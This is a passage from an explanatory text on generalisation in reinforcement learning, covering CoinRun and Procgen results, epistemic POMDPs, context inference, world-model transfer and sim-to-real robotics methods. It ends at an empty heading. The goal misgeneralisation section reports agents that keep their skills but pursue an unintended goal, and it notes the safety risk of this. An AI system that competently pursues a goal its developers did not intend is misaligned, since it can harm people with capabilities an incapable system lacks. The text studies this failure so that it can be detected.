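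Test contexts can differ from training contexts in three ways. Suppose a simulated walker trains with loads of 0 to 10 kilograms, and the light loads always come with slippery floors and the heavy ones with rough floors. A new light load on a slippery floor is interpolation, because similar cases occurred in training. A 10-kilogram load on a slippery floor is combinatorial interpolation, because training included both values but never together. The policy may fail there if it learned to take long steps whenever the load is heavy. A 20-kilogram load is extrapolation, because it lies outside the training range.

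A developer can test these cases separately only if the simulator has settings for load and friction. In Procgen, a single seed determines everything about a level, so the developer can choose how many levels to train on but not how the test levels differ from them.

### How many levels a policy needs

Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game built to keep training and test levels separate. The character starts at the far left of each level, must avoid obstacles and monsters, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin at the far right. The team trained agents on different numbers of levels for 256 million steps each, then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows how often they reached the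 coin.

| Training levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

The larger network's success on its training levels barely changed, so that score could not be used to predict the failures on new levels. In a maze game that required memory, agents needed even more variety in training. They solved 68% of new mazes after training on 1,000 mazes and 99% after training on 128,000.

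*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to the 16 games of Procgen and found that closing the gap took up to 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding levels also improved the score on the training levels. The team attributes this to easier levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

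CoinRun has been nearly solved since 2018 for agents that can play thousands of levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, in which the agent trains only on recordings of 200 levels, without playing the game. The paper's method scored 6.20 out of 10 on unseen CoinRun levels, reaching the coin in about 62% of them. The best earlier method tested scored 5.31. These scores are less impressive than they look, because Procgen's creators found that an agent trained with its view blanked out still scores about 5. The new method also led on the other six games tested, by 19% to 47%.

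### Memorised levels and irrelevant details

The Procgen paper shows how much an agent can rely on memorising levels. Agents trained on levels that always came in the same order became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the order was random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

A policy has to recognise a level to use a memorised solution, and many features of the image can identify the level. Procgen varies the background and artwork as well as the layout. If only one of 100 training levels has a particular background, a policy can learn to jump at a certain point whenever that background appears. With 10,000 levels, many share a background but need different jumps, so the policy has to use the obstacles to decide when to jump.

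Data augmentation disrupts these cues during training. In the CoinRun experiments, which trained on 500 levels, covering random rectangles of the image with random colours improved success on new levels. Batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, and a penalty on large weights also helped. Combining all three methods was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they fix much the same problem.

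### When the best training policy is a poor choice

Suppose a treasure lies behind one of two doors. An agent earns 10 points for opening the right door and nothing for opening the wrong one, and opening either door ends the episode. A pattern on the wall shows which door is right, but it is hard to read. The agent can also look through a window, which always reveals the treasure, but it loses 1 point for doing so.

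After enough training on a fixed set of levels, the network reads every training pattern correctly. Looking through the window then only loses a point, so training eliminates it. If the network can read 40% of the patterns on new levels with certainty and has to guess on the other 60%, it opens the right door 70% of the time.

| Policy | Average return, training levels | Average return, new levels |
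|---|---|---|
| Always trust the pattern | 10 | 7 |
| Always look through the window | 9 | 9 |
| Look only when the pattern is unclear | 10 | 9.4 |

The first policy is the best possible on the training levels but the worst of the three on new ones. The third does equally well in training, but the agent gets no extra reward for learning it because no training pattern remains unclear.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a general account of this problem. Many possible environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training. Let D be that training evidence and P(M | D) the probability that M is the true environment. At the start of each test episode, the agent is in effect placed in an environment drawn from P(M | D) without being told which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, short for partially observable Markov decision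 process. They prove that if the prior over environments is right, a policy's expected return at test time is

E[return of π in M | D]

so the best policy for new contexts is the one with the highest average over all the environments that remain possible. In the example, the wall pattern fully determines the answer, but the agent's limited training leaves it unsure what the pattern means. If it knew the meaning, it would go straight to a door. Since it does not, gathering information is worth a point.

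This uncertainty matters less in ordinary classification, where the best answer is still the most likely label. It matters more when a classifier gets several attempts. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent to name the item of clothing in a photograph. It could guess as many times as it needed, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. On new photographs, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked through the remaining labels, did better on new photographs and equally well on the training ones.

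An agent can lose many points by repeating a wrong guess. Suppose there are ten labels, a limit of 20 guesses, and a first guess that is right 80% of the time. An agent that repeats a wrong first guess until it reaches the limit loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 points per photograph. If the agent instead tries the other nine labels in random order, it makes an average of five wrong guesses when the first is wrong, including the first, and loses an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point per photograph.

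The same reasoning may explain why randomness helps. In the CoinRun experiments, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or rewarding it for acting less predictably, improved success on new levels more than augmentation or the other standard techniques. These agents trained twice as long as the original ones, which complicates the comparison. A partly random policy is less likely to repeat a useless action forever, though it does not learn when to look for information. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, uses an ensemble of policies to approximate the best policy under uncertainty and improved results on several Procgen games.

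### A skill that transfers with the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

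Every training level rewarded both goals equally because the coin was always at the right-hand end, so more levels of the same kind could not have separated them. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than the 2018 agents needed for near-perfect scores on new levels with the coin in its usual place. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent used to judge how often the coin is collected in passing. The paper notes that the small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

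Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ, through the new environment:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules of behaviour d

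Here η is a prior probability. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average, the first explanation makes its paths more probable than the second does. Many arbitrary rules could explain an agent that walks into a wall and stays there, but an agent that crosses a dozen varied levels and always finishes at the right-hand end is easier to explain by a goal.

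The distinction matters for safety because an incapable agent can usually cause only accidental damage, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that an incapable one never would. Developers should also measure the two failures separately, because a low score can result from either. Langosco and colleagues did this by counting how often agents died or got stuck, and how often they reached the end without the coin.

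Their other experiments show that the mistaken goal can take several forms:

- Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered.
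- Agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. The maze agents, however, kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner. Developers therefore have to test how much variation is needed, and they must first suspect that position is the problem.

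Moving the coin causes covariate shift without coverage. The right action for a given screen has not changed, but no training screen showed the coin in the middle of a level. This is also shortcut learning, although here the shortcut shapes a whole sequence of skilled actions.

### Choosing which environments to train on

Many randomly generated levels teach an agent little because they are already easy for it or still far too hard. Unsupervised environment design instead uses a second program, called the teacher, to choose levels with high regret:

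regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return

Regret is the difference between the score the best policy would earn on a level and the score the agent earns. If the best policy would earn 10 points and the agent earns 4, the regret is 6 and the level is worth practising. Regret is zero on a level the agent has mastered, and also on an impossible level, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

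The best possible return is usually unknown, so methods need a substitute. Prioritized Level Replay scores each level by how wrong the agent's predictions were:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the agent's estimate of future return, taken before and after the step, and γ discounts later rewards. A large δ means that the agent misjudged the state and may have something to learn there. The method more often replays levels with high scores and levels it has not used for a while.

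Güzel and colleagues combined this with a world model, a network that predicts what an environment will do next. They trained it on a million recorded steps per game from expert, half-trained and random players. The model generates each new screen from the previous four screens and the actions taken, and the agent trains entirely in episodes generated this way. They used the scoring rule, which counts only positive δ, to choose which starting points to reuse and how long each episode should last.

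Their comparisons separate the effect of the world model from that of the selection rule. Imitating the recorded actions gave an average score of 3.9 over the seven games. Training in the world model with random starting points and episode lengths gave 4.0, and adding the selection rule gave 5.0. Nearly all of the gain came from choosing what to practise, though the averages are only a rough guide because the games use different scales. Training one agent took about four days on a single graphics card.

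A teacher can select only from the levels that the generator can produce. If every CoinRun level has its coin at the right-hand end, the teacher can find the hardest jumps but can't find a level that separates the coin from the wall. The 2% of levels with a moved coin provided that separation, which no selection of ordinary levels could have done.

### Inferring the context from recent experience

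Some environments look identical but require opposite actions. Suppose pushing a lever forward moves a cart right in half of the environments and left in the others. A policy that observes only the cart's position and speed must act the same way in both kinds, so it will be wrong in one. Training on more environments of both kinds cannot help. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) reduces the problem to a hidden bit and a binary action, where the reward depends on whether the two differ.

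A policy with a memory can solve the cart problem by pushing once and observing the result. If a wrong push wastes two steps, one to make it and one to undo it, the test wastes one step on average. That is a small loss in a 100-step episode, and the policy can control the cart correctly from then on.

In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the Actuator Inversion Benchmark around such cases. In some of its environments the controls reverse or swap, while in others only physical quantities such as gravity or friction change. They call contexts overlapping if a single policy can do well in all of them without memory or knowledge of the context. They trained each agent on 20 contexts, then tested it on 20 new ones inside the training range and 20 outside it.

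Their method, DMA*-SH, has three steps:

1. An encoder reads a short window of recent states, actions and resulting changes, and compresses it into eight numbers.
2. A second network, called a hypernetwork, turns those numbers into some of the weights of a model that predicts the next change of state. The encoder and hypernetwork train only on the accuracy of these predictions.
3. The policy and the value estimate use the same generated weights, so their behaviour changes when the inferred context does.

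The table gives average scores, scaled so that most fall between 0 and 1, over the training contexts and both sets of new ones.

| Method | What it knows about the context | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Nothing | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago, a recurrent agent | Its own memory of the episode | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context added to the input | True value | 0.71 | 0.74 |
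| Decision Adapter, a hypernetwork | True value | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Basic DMA, inferred context added to the input | Estimate from recent steps | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA*-SH | Estimate from recent steps | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Domain randomisation here means training one policy on all the contexts without identifying them. It worked nearly as well as the other methods when contexts overlapped, but failed when the controls could reverse. In one environment, a simulated walker with varying strength and gravity, it was enough on its own.

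Adding an estimate of the context to the policy's input worked almost as well as adding the true value, with scores of 0.72 and 0.74 on non-overlapping contexts. How the network used the context made more difference. Reversing a control means multiplying the action by −1, which is easy for a network whose weights change with the context but awkward for one that receives the context as an extra input. This probably explains how DMA*-SH beat methods that were given the true context. On held-out contexts alone, it scored 58.1% higher than domain randomisation, 11.5% higher than adding the true context to the input, and 4.6% higher than the Decision Adapter.

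The approach depends on recent experience containing evidence of the context. An agent can learn which way the controls work from a few pushes, but it can't tell from watching a character run and jump that the developer wanted the character to get the coin. Benad and colleagues kept the reward the same in every context and warn that their method may be less effective when the context changes the reward. Errors in the learned prediction model can also spread to the policy.

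### Reusing a world model somewhere else

A world model that has learned how actions work should, in principle, remain useful in any place where the rules are the same. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this in a simple grid world of four rooms, each 13 cells wide. The agent could turn left, turn right or move forward one cell unless something blocked it. They trained two kinds of world model in one room, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, then measured their predictions in the other rooms without further training. Their measure was

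G = log₁₀(prediction error in the new place / average error in the training room)

so a value of 1 means that the error grew tenfold.

The result depended on how the agent observed the room. Both models became much less accurate in new rooms when their input was the agent's coordinates and direction. Their accuracy was far more stable when the input was the agent's direction and its distance to the nearest obstacle on each side. Models given all of this information fell in between, so adding coordinates to the distances made them worse.

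The new rooms also had different layouts, which could have caused some of the errors. Mesbah and Wu therefore made an exact copy of the training room and placed it 26 or 39 cells away. The walls had the same relative positions and actions had the same effects, but models that used coordinates still lost accuracy. A step to the right adds 1 to the horizontal coordinate everywhere, but a network trained on the coordinates of one room has no examples to constrain its predictions for coordinates three rooms away. The model that used distances to the walls received the same inputs as in training, because those distances were the same in the copy.

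TD-MPC compresses its observations into a learned internal representation before making predictions, but this did not reliably remove the irrelevant coordinates. A simple classifier trained to predict the agent's direction from the representation in the first room did not always work in the other rooms.

This was a small, preliminary study. It measured single-step prediction errors, not how much reward a policy would lose. Distance readings also suit this shift unusually well, whereas a robot's camera image, for example, mixes information that stays useful in a new building with details of the old one. But moving an unchanged room is about the easiest shift for a world model to handle, so a developer can use the same test as a minimum requirement.

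### New rewards in a familiar environment

"Zero-shot reinforcement learning" has a second meaning, in which the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. The agent first trains without rewards, either by exploring or by using recordings. A user then specifies a task, such as running backwards or reaching a certain corner, and the agent produces a policy for it without further training.

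Many of these methods use successor features. Let ψ(s) be a list of numbers describing state s, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = ψ(s) · z. For a policy π, the successor features of taking action a in state s are

F(s, a) = E[ψ(s₁) + γψ(s₂) + γ²ψ(s₃) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The expected return is then F(s, a) · z. The method learns F in advance for a whole family of policies, each suited to a different z. When a new reward arrives, it needs only to find z and use the matching policy.

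Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn how much time each policy will spend in each future state. They express this as the product of a forward part, for the current state and action, and a backward part, for the future state. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to predict its own internal representation of future states. The paper compares the two methods on 65 tasks, using data recorded without rewards.

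| Tasks | Input | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, average return out of 1,000 | Images | 456 | 629 |
| Movement, average return out of 1,000 | Body sensors | 648 | 661 |
| Navigation and object handling, success rate | Images | 39.9% | 41.3% |
| Navigation and object handling, success rate | Body sensors or positions | 39.0% | 38.0% |

TD-JEPA's advantage was large only for image-based movement tasks. It also needs a sample of states labelled with the new reward to find z, so the agent receives some information about its task.

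These results are little evidence of how an agent will perform under new dynamics, because F depends on how actions change the state. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a short corridor. One step left or right takes it to that end, where it stays. Let ψ be +1 at the right end and −1 at the left end, with γ = 0.9. Stepping right gives F = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and stepping left gives −10. The agent steps right if the user rewards the right end (z = 1) and left if the user rewards the left end (z = −1), so it earns 10 in both cases without new training.

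Reversing the controls makes the agent's stored values of F wrong for both actions, so the agent goes to the wrong end whichever reward the user chooses and earns −10 each time. A better estimate of z cannot help, because z describes only the reward. Bagatella and colleagues' method assumes a single fixed rule for how actions change the state, and its zero-shot scores measure success under that rule.

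## Moving policies from simulation to robots

Aljalbout and colleagues give exact definitions of the reality gap and the performance gap. Let T_sim and T_real give the probability of each next state after action a in state s. The part of the reality gap that comes from dynamics is

average of D(T_sim(· | s, a), T_real(· | s, a)) over real states and actions

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. A similar average over sensor readings gives the part that comes from perception. The performance gap of a policy π is

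|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected return. As with the generalisation gap, a small value is not enough, and the developer should judge a policy mainly by J_real.

The gap between simulated and real performance can depend heavily on the policy's input, even with the same simulator and robot. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over from a surgeon in holding a retractor, the instrument that keeps a wound open. Its policy was trained only in simulation and received a mask marking the instrument in the camera image. It grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of 50 real ones. A version without the mask succeeded in 88% of simulated trials but 22% of real ones, presumably because it had learned to rely on parts of the image that the simulator rendered badly.

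### Sources of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues list the main differences between simulators and robots, with the symptom each is likely to cause.

| Part of the system | What the simulator assumes | Symptom on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Objects touch at points, with simple friction | Objects slip out of the hand |
| Dynamics | Wrong values for mass, inertia or friction | Movements overshoot or fall short |
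| Dynamics | Parts never wear or heat up | Performance drifts and vibrations appear |
| Sensing | Sensor noise is simple and random | The policy fails when errors follow a pattern, as at the edges of objects |
| Sensing | Rooms and surfaces look plain | The robot misses objects or gets lost |
| Actuation | Motors deliver the requested torque at once | Fast movements are jerky, late or unstable |
| Actuation | Motor electronics respond to the smallest command | Fine movements stick or jitter near zero speed |
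| System design | Messages always arrive on time | The robot freezes, slows down or jerks |
| System design | The controller runs at a different rate | The policy becomes unstable |

Different faults can cause the same symptom. Jerky movement, for example, may come from the motors or from late messages, so the developer should test a single joint before changing the simulator. Some differences between the simulator and the robot are software mismatches. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of the Jacobian, a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of a point on the arm. Some simulators calculate it at each link's centre of mass by default, while the real controller may use another point. Running the same controller with the same settings in simulation and on the robot removes this error without changing the simulated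 physics.

### How small errors add up

Let e be the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to any set of next states. This measure is called total variation distance. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and are the same in both worlds. After one step, the two distributions of states differ by at most e, and each further step adds at most e, so after t steps they differ by at most te. The expected reward at step t then differs by at most teR. With a discount factor g, the difference in return is at most

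Σ gᵗ · teR = g·e·R / (1 − g)²

This result is called the simulation lemma. With g = 0.99, the highest possible return is R / (1 − g) = 100R. If e = 0.001, the bound is 9.9R. If e = 0.01, the bound is 99R, which rules out almost nothing because it is close to the highest possible return.

The bound is loose because te eventually exceeds 1, and two probabilities can't differ by more than that. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the two distributions still overlap by at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. The difference in return is therefore at most

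R / (1 − g) − R / (1 − g(1 − e))

which is 9.0R for e = 0.001 and 49.7R for e = 0.01. They also prove that no better bound exists without further assumptions. Their example amounts to a robot that earns R for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, but in reality it falls with probability e at each step and earns nothing afterwards. With e = 0.01, it has a 63% chance of having fallen after 100 steps.

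Total variation can reach its maximum even when the simulator and the robot differ only slightly. If the simulator always places a foot at 10.0 cm and the real foot always lands at 10.1 cm, e is 1, although the policy may easily correct a millimetre at the next step. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how errors grow with the length of a task than for predicting a robot's score.

It also applies only to a fixed policy run in both the simulator and the real world. The policy that performs best in simulation can fall short of the best real-world policy by twice as much, because training selects whatever scores well in simulation. Suppose 1,000 candidate policies would all succeed 50% of the time on the robot, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The candidate that looks best will score about 66% in simulation but still succeed only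 50% of the time on the robot. Actual simulator errors are often worse than random ones. If the simulator miscalculates a contact and adds energy to the robot's foot, every policy that uses the error gets more reward, and training reinforces it.

### Fitting the simulator to the robot

System identification finds the simulator settings that best reproduce the robot's recorded movements. The developer records states x and commands u on the robot, then chooses the parameters θ that minimise

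Σ ‖x_real(t + 1) − f(x(t), u(t); θ)‖²

where f is the simulator's prediction of the next state.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates the mass, centre of mass, inertia and motor strength of a four-legged robot by simulating many candidate settings in parallel. The robot carried 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its own weight. The paper compares simulated and recorded motion over clips of varying length, because short clips miss slow effects and long simulations drift away from the recording even with good parameters.

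Ordinary movements may not reveal every parameter. Aljalbout and colleagues mention a robot pushing a block, where high resistance could come from mass, friction or both. At constant speed, a 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2 both need about 3.9 newtons. Pushing with 2 newtons more distinguishes the two blocks, because the lighter one accelerates twice as fast. Sobanbabu and colleagues' second stage applies this idea by automatically choosing commands that maximise the Fisher information about the parameters. It then fits the simulator again.

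They trained policies with each set of parameters and measured the errors on real robots. The table gives errors relative to a policy trained on the standard robot model with the payload added.

| Task | Standard model | Standard model, wider randomisation | Fitted model | Fitted with chosen commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump forwards | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
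| Follow a velocity | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow a tilt | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Humanoid, follow a velocity | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.87 | Not tested |

With the chosen commands, the robot missed its 85-centimetre jump by 3.6 centimetres.

The fit also has to use the right kind of equation. Real motors deliver less torque than requested when the requested torque is high. Multiplying every torque by a constant raised the forward-jump error by 30%, because it also weakened small torques, which the motor delivers correctly. A curve that flattens only at high torque, with a separate limit for each type of joint, cut the error by 45%.

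A better fit also raises success rates in manipulation. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025) describes a tool that tries many simulator settings at once and keeps the one that best matches a single calibration run, in under four minutes. The researchers trained ten policies with the best-fitting settings, ten with the median ones and ten with the worst. On the real robot, 8 policies from the best-fitting group grasped the object, compared with 3 from the median group and 0 from the worst. Chance could explain the difference between 8 and 3, but not the difference between 8 and 0.

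### Varying the simulator during training

Domain randomisation accepts that some parameters will remain uncertain. The developer chooses a distribution p(ξ) over simulator settings ξ, and training looks for the policy with the highest average return:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The randomized settings can include friction, mass, delays, lighting and textures. Drone navigation was one of the first uses of this method. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues used it to train an object detector on simulated images with random appearances. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using a program that widened the range of settings as the policy improved. Aljalbout and colleagues also credit the method with contributing to the drone that outraced human champions in 2023.

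*RoboSeek* (2025) gives success rates for a robot arm on four household tasks, with and without randomisation.

| Task | Simulation | Real robot | Real robot, no randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Pour milk | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Scoop cereal | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| Pour food | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Randomisation more than doubled the average real success rate, from 33% to 74%, though a gap of 15 points to simulation remained.

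Training over too wide a range of simulated conditions makes a policy cautious. Suppose a robot gets a reward of v for running at v metres per second, but falls and gets no reward if v exceeds a limit set by the floor's grip. The real limit is 3. If training varies the limit evenly between 2.8 and 3.2, the best policy runs at 2.8. If training varies it evenly between 1 and 4, the average reward for speeds in that range is v(4 − v)/3, which is highest at v = 2, so the robot runs a third slower than it could.

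Sobanbabu and colleagues found the same drawback on real robots. Widening the randomisation increased the error on four of the five tasks, although the increase for the humanoid was small compared with the measurement error. They still trained their fitted policies with the normal, narrower range of randomisation, so fitting and randomisation work well together.

The developer can also estimate the range from real data. Applying neural posterior estimation to recordings of the robot gives a distribution over simulator parameters that can serve as p(ξ). For the pushed block, this distribution would include a light block with high friction and a heavy block with low friction, but not a heavy block with high friction.

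Randomisation is now routine for walking robots, including the two humanoids described at the start. *AGILE* (2026) reports that policies for five humanoid tasks, including standing up and dancing, transferred to hardware. During development, the main failures came from poorly modelled motors and contacts and from movements too aggressive for real motors. The team addressed both with randomisation and training penalties for such movements. It had no motion-capture system, so it judged the hardware results by eye.

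### Inferring the physics from recent motion

A robot that could measure the floor's grip would not need to run at 2 metres per second. Rapid motor adaptation, which Kumar and colleagues introduced for legged robots in 2021, trains a policy to infer such conditions:

1. In simulation, the policy receives a short code, z, that a network calculates from the true friction, payload and motor strength.
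2. A second network learns to predict z from the robot's recent states and actions.
3. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the policy uses the predicted code.

Prediction is possible because the same command moves a heavily loaded leg less than an unloaded one. The policy can then be cautious only on slippery floors, which is not possible when domain randomisation produces a single fixed behaviour. This prediction is a form of the context inference discussed for reversed controls.

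In teacher-student training, a teacher policy trains with information that only the simulator can supply, such as the floor's friction. A student policy that receives only sensor readings learns to copy the teacher's actions. The student may miss a useful skill, such as testing how slippery the floor is, because the teacher receives the friction as an input and doesn't need to test for it.

*Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) adds a deliberate test movement, from which a network estimates how strongly the robot arm responds to a command, how late it responds and how far it drifts. The system then adjusts the commands and leaves the policy unchanged. On simulated tasks with dynamics absent from training, success rose from 61.0% to 89.7%. Correcting only the strength of the response reduced success to 38.0%, probably because the network's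 estimate of strength counted delay and drift as weakness. Correcting strength and delay but not drift gave 78.0%.

Inference works best for changes that resemble those in training. *CAPABLE* (2026) presents a policy that infers joint faults from a robot's movements. The policy did better than a comparison policy with a memory when joints locked or when friction or damping increased, all of which suppress motion, but not when a joint lost part of its strength or range. Both studies used simulated robots, so they don't show how well inference works for effects that no simulator setting can produce.

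### Learning a correction to the simulator

System identification cannot help if the simulator's equations leave something out. The developer can instead train a network, r, on the difference between predicted and recorded states, and add it to the simulator:

next state = f(s, a) + r(s, a)

In 2021, Bauersfeld and colleagues used this approach for fast drones, combining an aerodynamic model with a network that predicted the forces and torques the aerodynamic model missed. More recently, Krinner and colleagues used a learned world model for fast drone racing from camera images, and gave it the drone's exact state during training (cited in Aljalbout and colleagues).

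Another option is to correct the action before it enters the simulator, replacing f(s, a) with f(s, a + δ(s, a)). ASAP, a method for humanoid robots, does this. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) extends ASAP by learning a separate correction for each group of similar movements, because one correction may not suit them all.

Learned models are particularly useful for motors that are hard to describe with equations. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026) applies one, called an actuator network, to an arm driven by air-filled artificial muscles. Policies trained entirely in simulation worked on the real arm for reaching, catching a ball in a cup and returning table-tennis balls. The table-tennis policy matched an earlier one trained on the real robot and used much less real data. The actuator network had learned only from movements without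 a ball, so its success in the cup task suggests it tolerates some unfamiliar loads.

A correction can only be trusted near the recorded data. The learned simulator described earlier, whose recordings contained no falls, produced policies that fell every time. Outside the recordings, an equation with a fitted mass still obeys the laws of mechanics, while a network may predict anything. It is therefore safest to fit the physical parameters first and leave as little as possible for the network to learn.

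### Training on simulated and real data together

The developer may also have some real demonstrations, usually recorded while a person controls the robot remotely. Joint training, or co-training, uses them alongside simulated ones. The loss is

α × average loss on simulated data + (1 − α) × average loss on real data

where α is the share of each training batch that comes from simulation. Most studies train the policy to imitate the demonstrated actions instead of maximising a reward.

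*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested training on simulated and real demonstrations together, using a robot arm and a humanoid. With only 20 or 50 real demonstrations per task, the average success rate over six real tasks was 45.3%. Adding thousands of simulated demonstrations raised it to 83.2%. Part of this gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, which went from 10% to 100%. The other five tasks gained 27 points on average.

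The share of simulated data in the mixture, α, needed careful tuning. For moving a cup, with 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, the best α was 99%. An equal mixture was worse, perhaps because the network trained on each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one, which encourages memorisation. Raising α to between 99.5% and 99.9% reduced success from 95% to as low as 60%.

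In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task, pushing a T-shaped block into position, in more than 800 real trials. With 10 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised success from 2 of 20 trials to 14. With 50, it raised success from 10 to 19. These results come from the best of several mixtures of real and simulated data, so they somewhat overstate the benefit of joint training, but every mixture beat real data alone at both sizes.

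A further experiment used a second simulator in place of the real world to control the differences. Correcting the physics raised success by 15.5 points. Making the images identical helped when the physics was also identical, but slightly lowered success when the physics differed. Telling the policy which world it was in reversed that drop. When the physics differs, the same image calls for different actions in the two worlds, which is a concept shift. The policy then needs to tell the worlds apart, so the feature matching used in population genetics could do harm here.

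More simulated data cannot fully replace real data. In the same experiments, the policy's squared error in predicting actions was roughly proportional to

(simulated demonstrations)^−0.285 × (real demonstrations)^−0.587

Doubling the number of simulated demonstrations cut the error by about 18%, while doubling the number of real ones cut it by about 33%. The success rate eventually levelled off as simulated data increased, but it levelled off at a higher value when there was more real data.

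*Getting Out and Getting Back* (Liu, Kim et al., 2026) measured how much simulator quality matters for a robot hand that picked objects from a moving belt and sorted them. After training on 100 real demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 52% of 50 real trials. Adding 1,500 simulated demonstrations from a calibrated simulator raised its success rate to 86%. When the simulated demonstrations came from an uncalibrated simulator and used movements unlike a person's, the rate was 58%. Calibration added 18 points on average and human-like movement added 10, but many of the confidence intervals overlapped.

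Joint training can also include reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (2026) describes a policy that first learns to imitate simulated and real demonstrations, then is trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. During this second stage, an additional loss on the real demonstrations keeps the policy close to behaviour that works on the robot.

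Some recent policies are trained without real demonstrations of the task. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports that a humanoid completed 43.3% of real tasks that combined walking with handling objects after training on 100 simulated demonstrations, and 46.7% after training on 100 real ones. When the starting position, table or objects changed, a policy trained on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 69% of trials, compared with 23% for the policy trained on 100 real demonstrations.

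*SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern for a wheeled robot with two arms. A policy fine-tuned on 200 real demonstrations per task completed 67.8% of the steps in the kitchen where the team recorded them, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a home. The simulation-trained policy averaged 54.4% and performed consistently across all three places. The pantry and home tests covered fewer tasks, so the figures are not exactly comparable. But real training data do not prevent distribution shift if they all come from one room.

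### How many real trials to run

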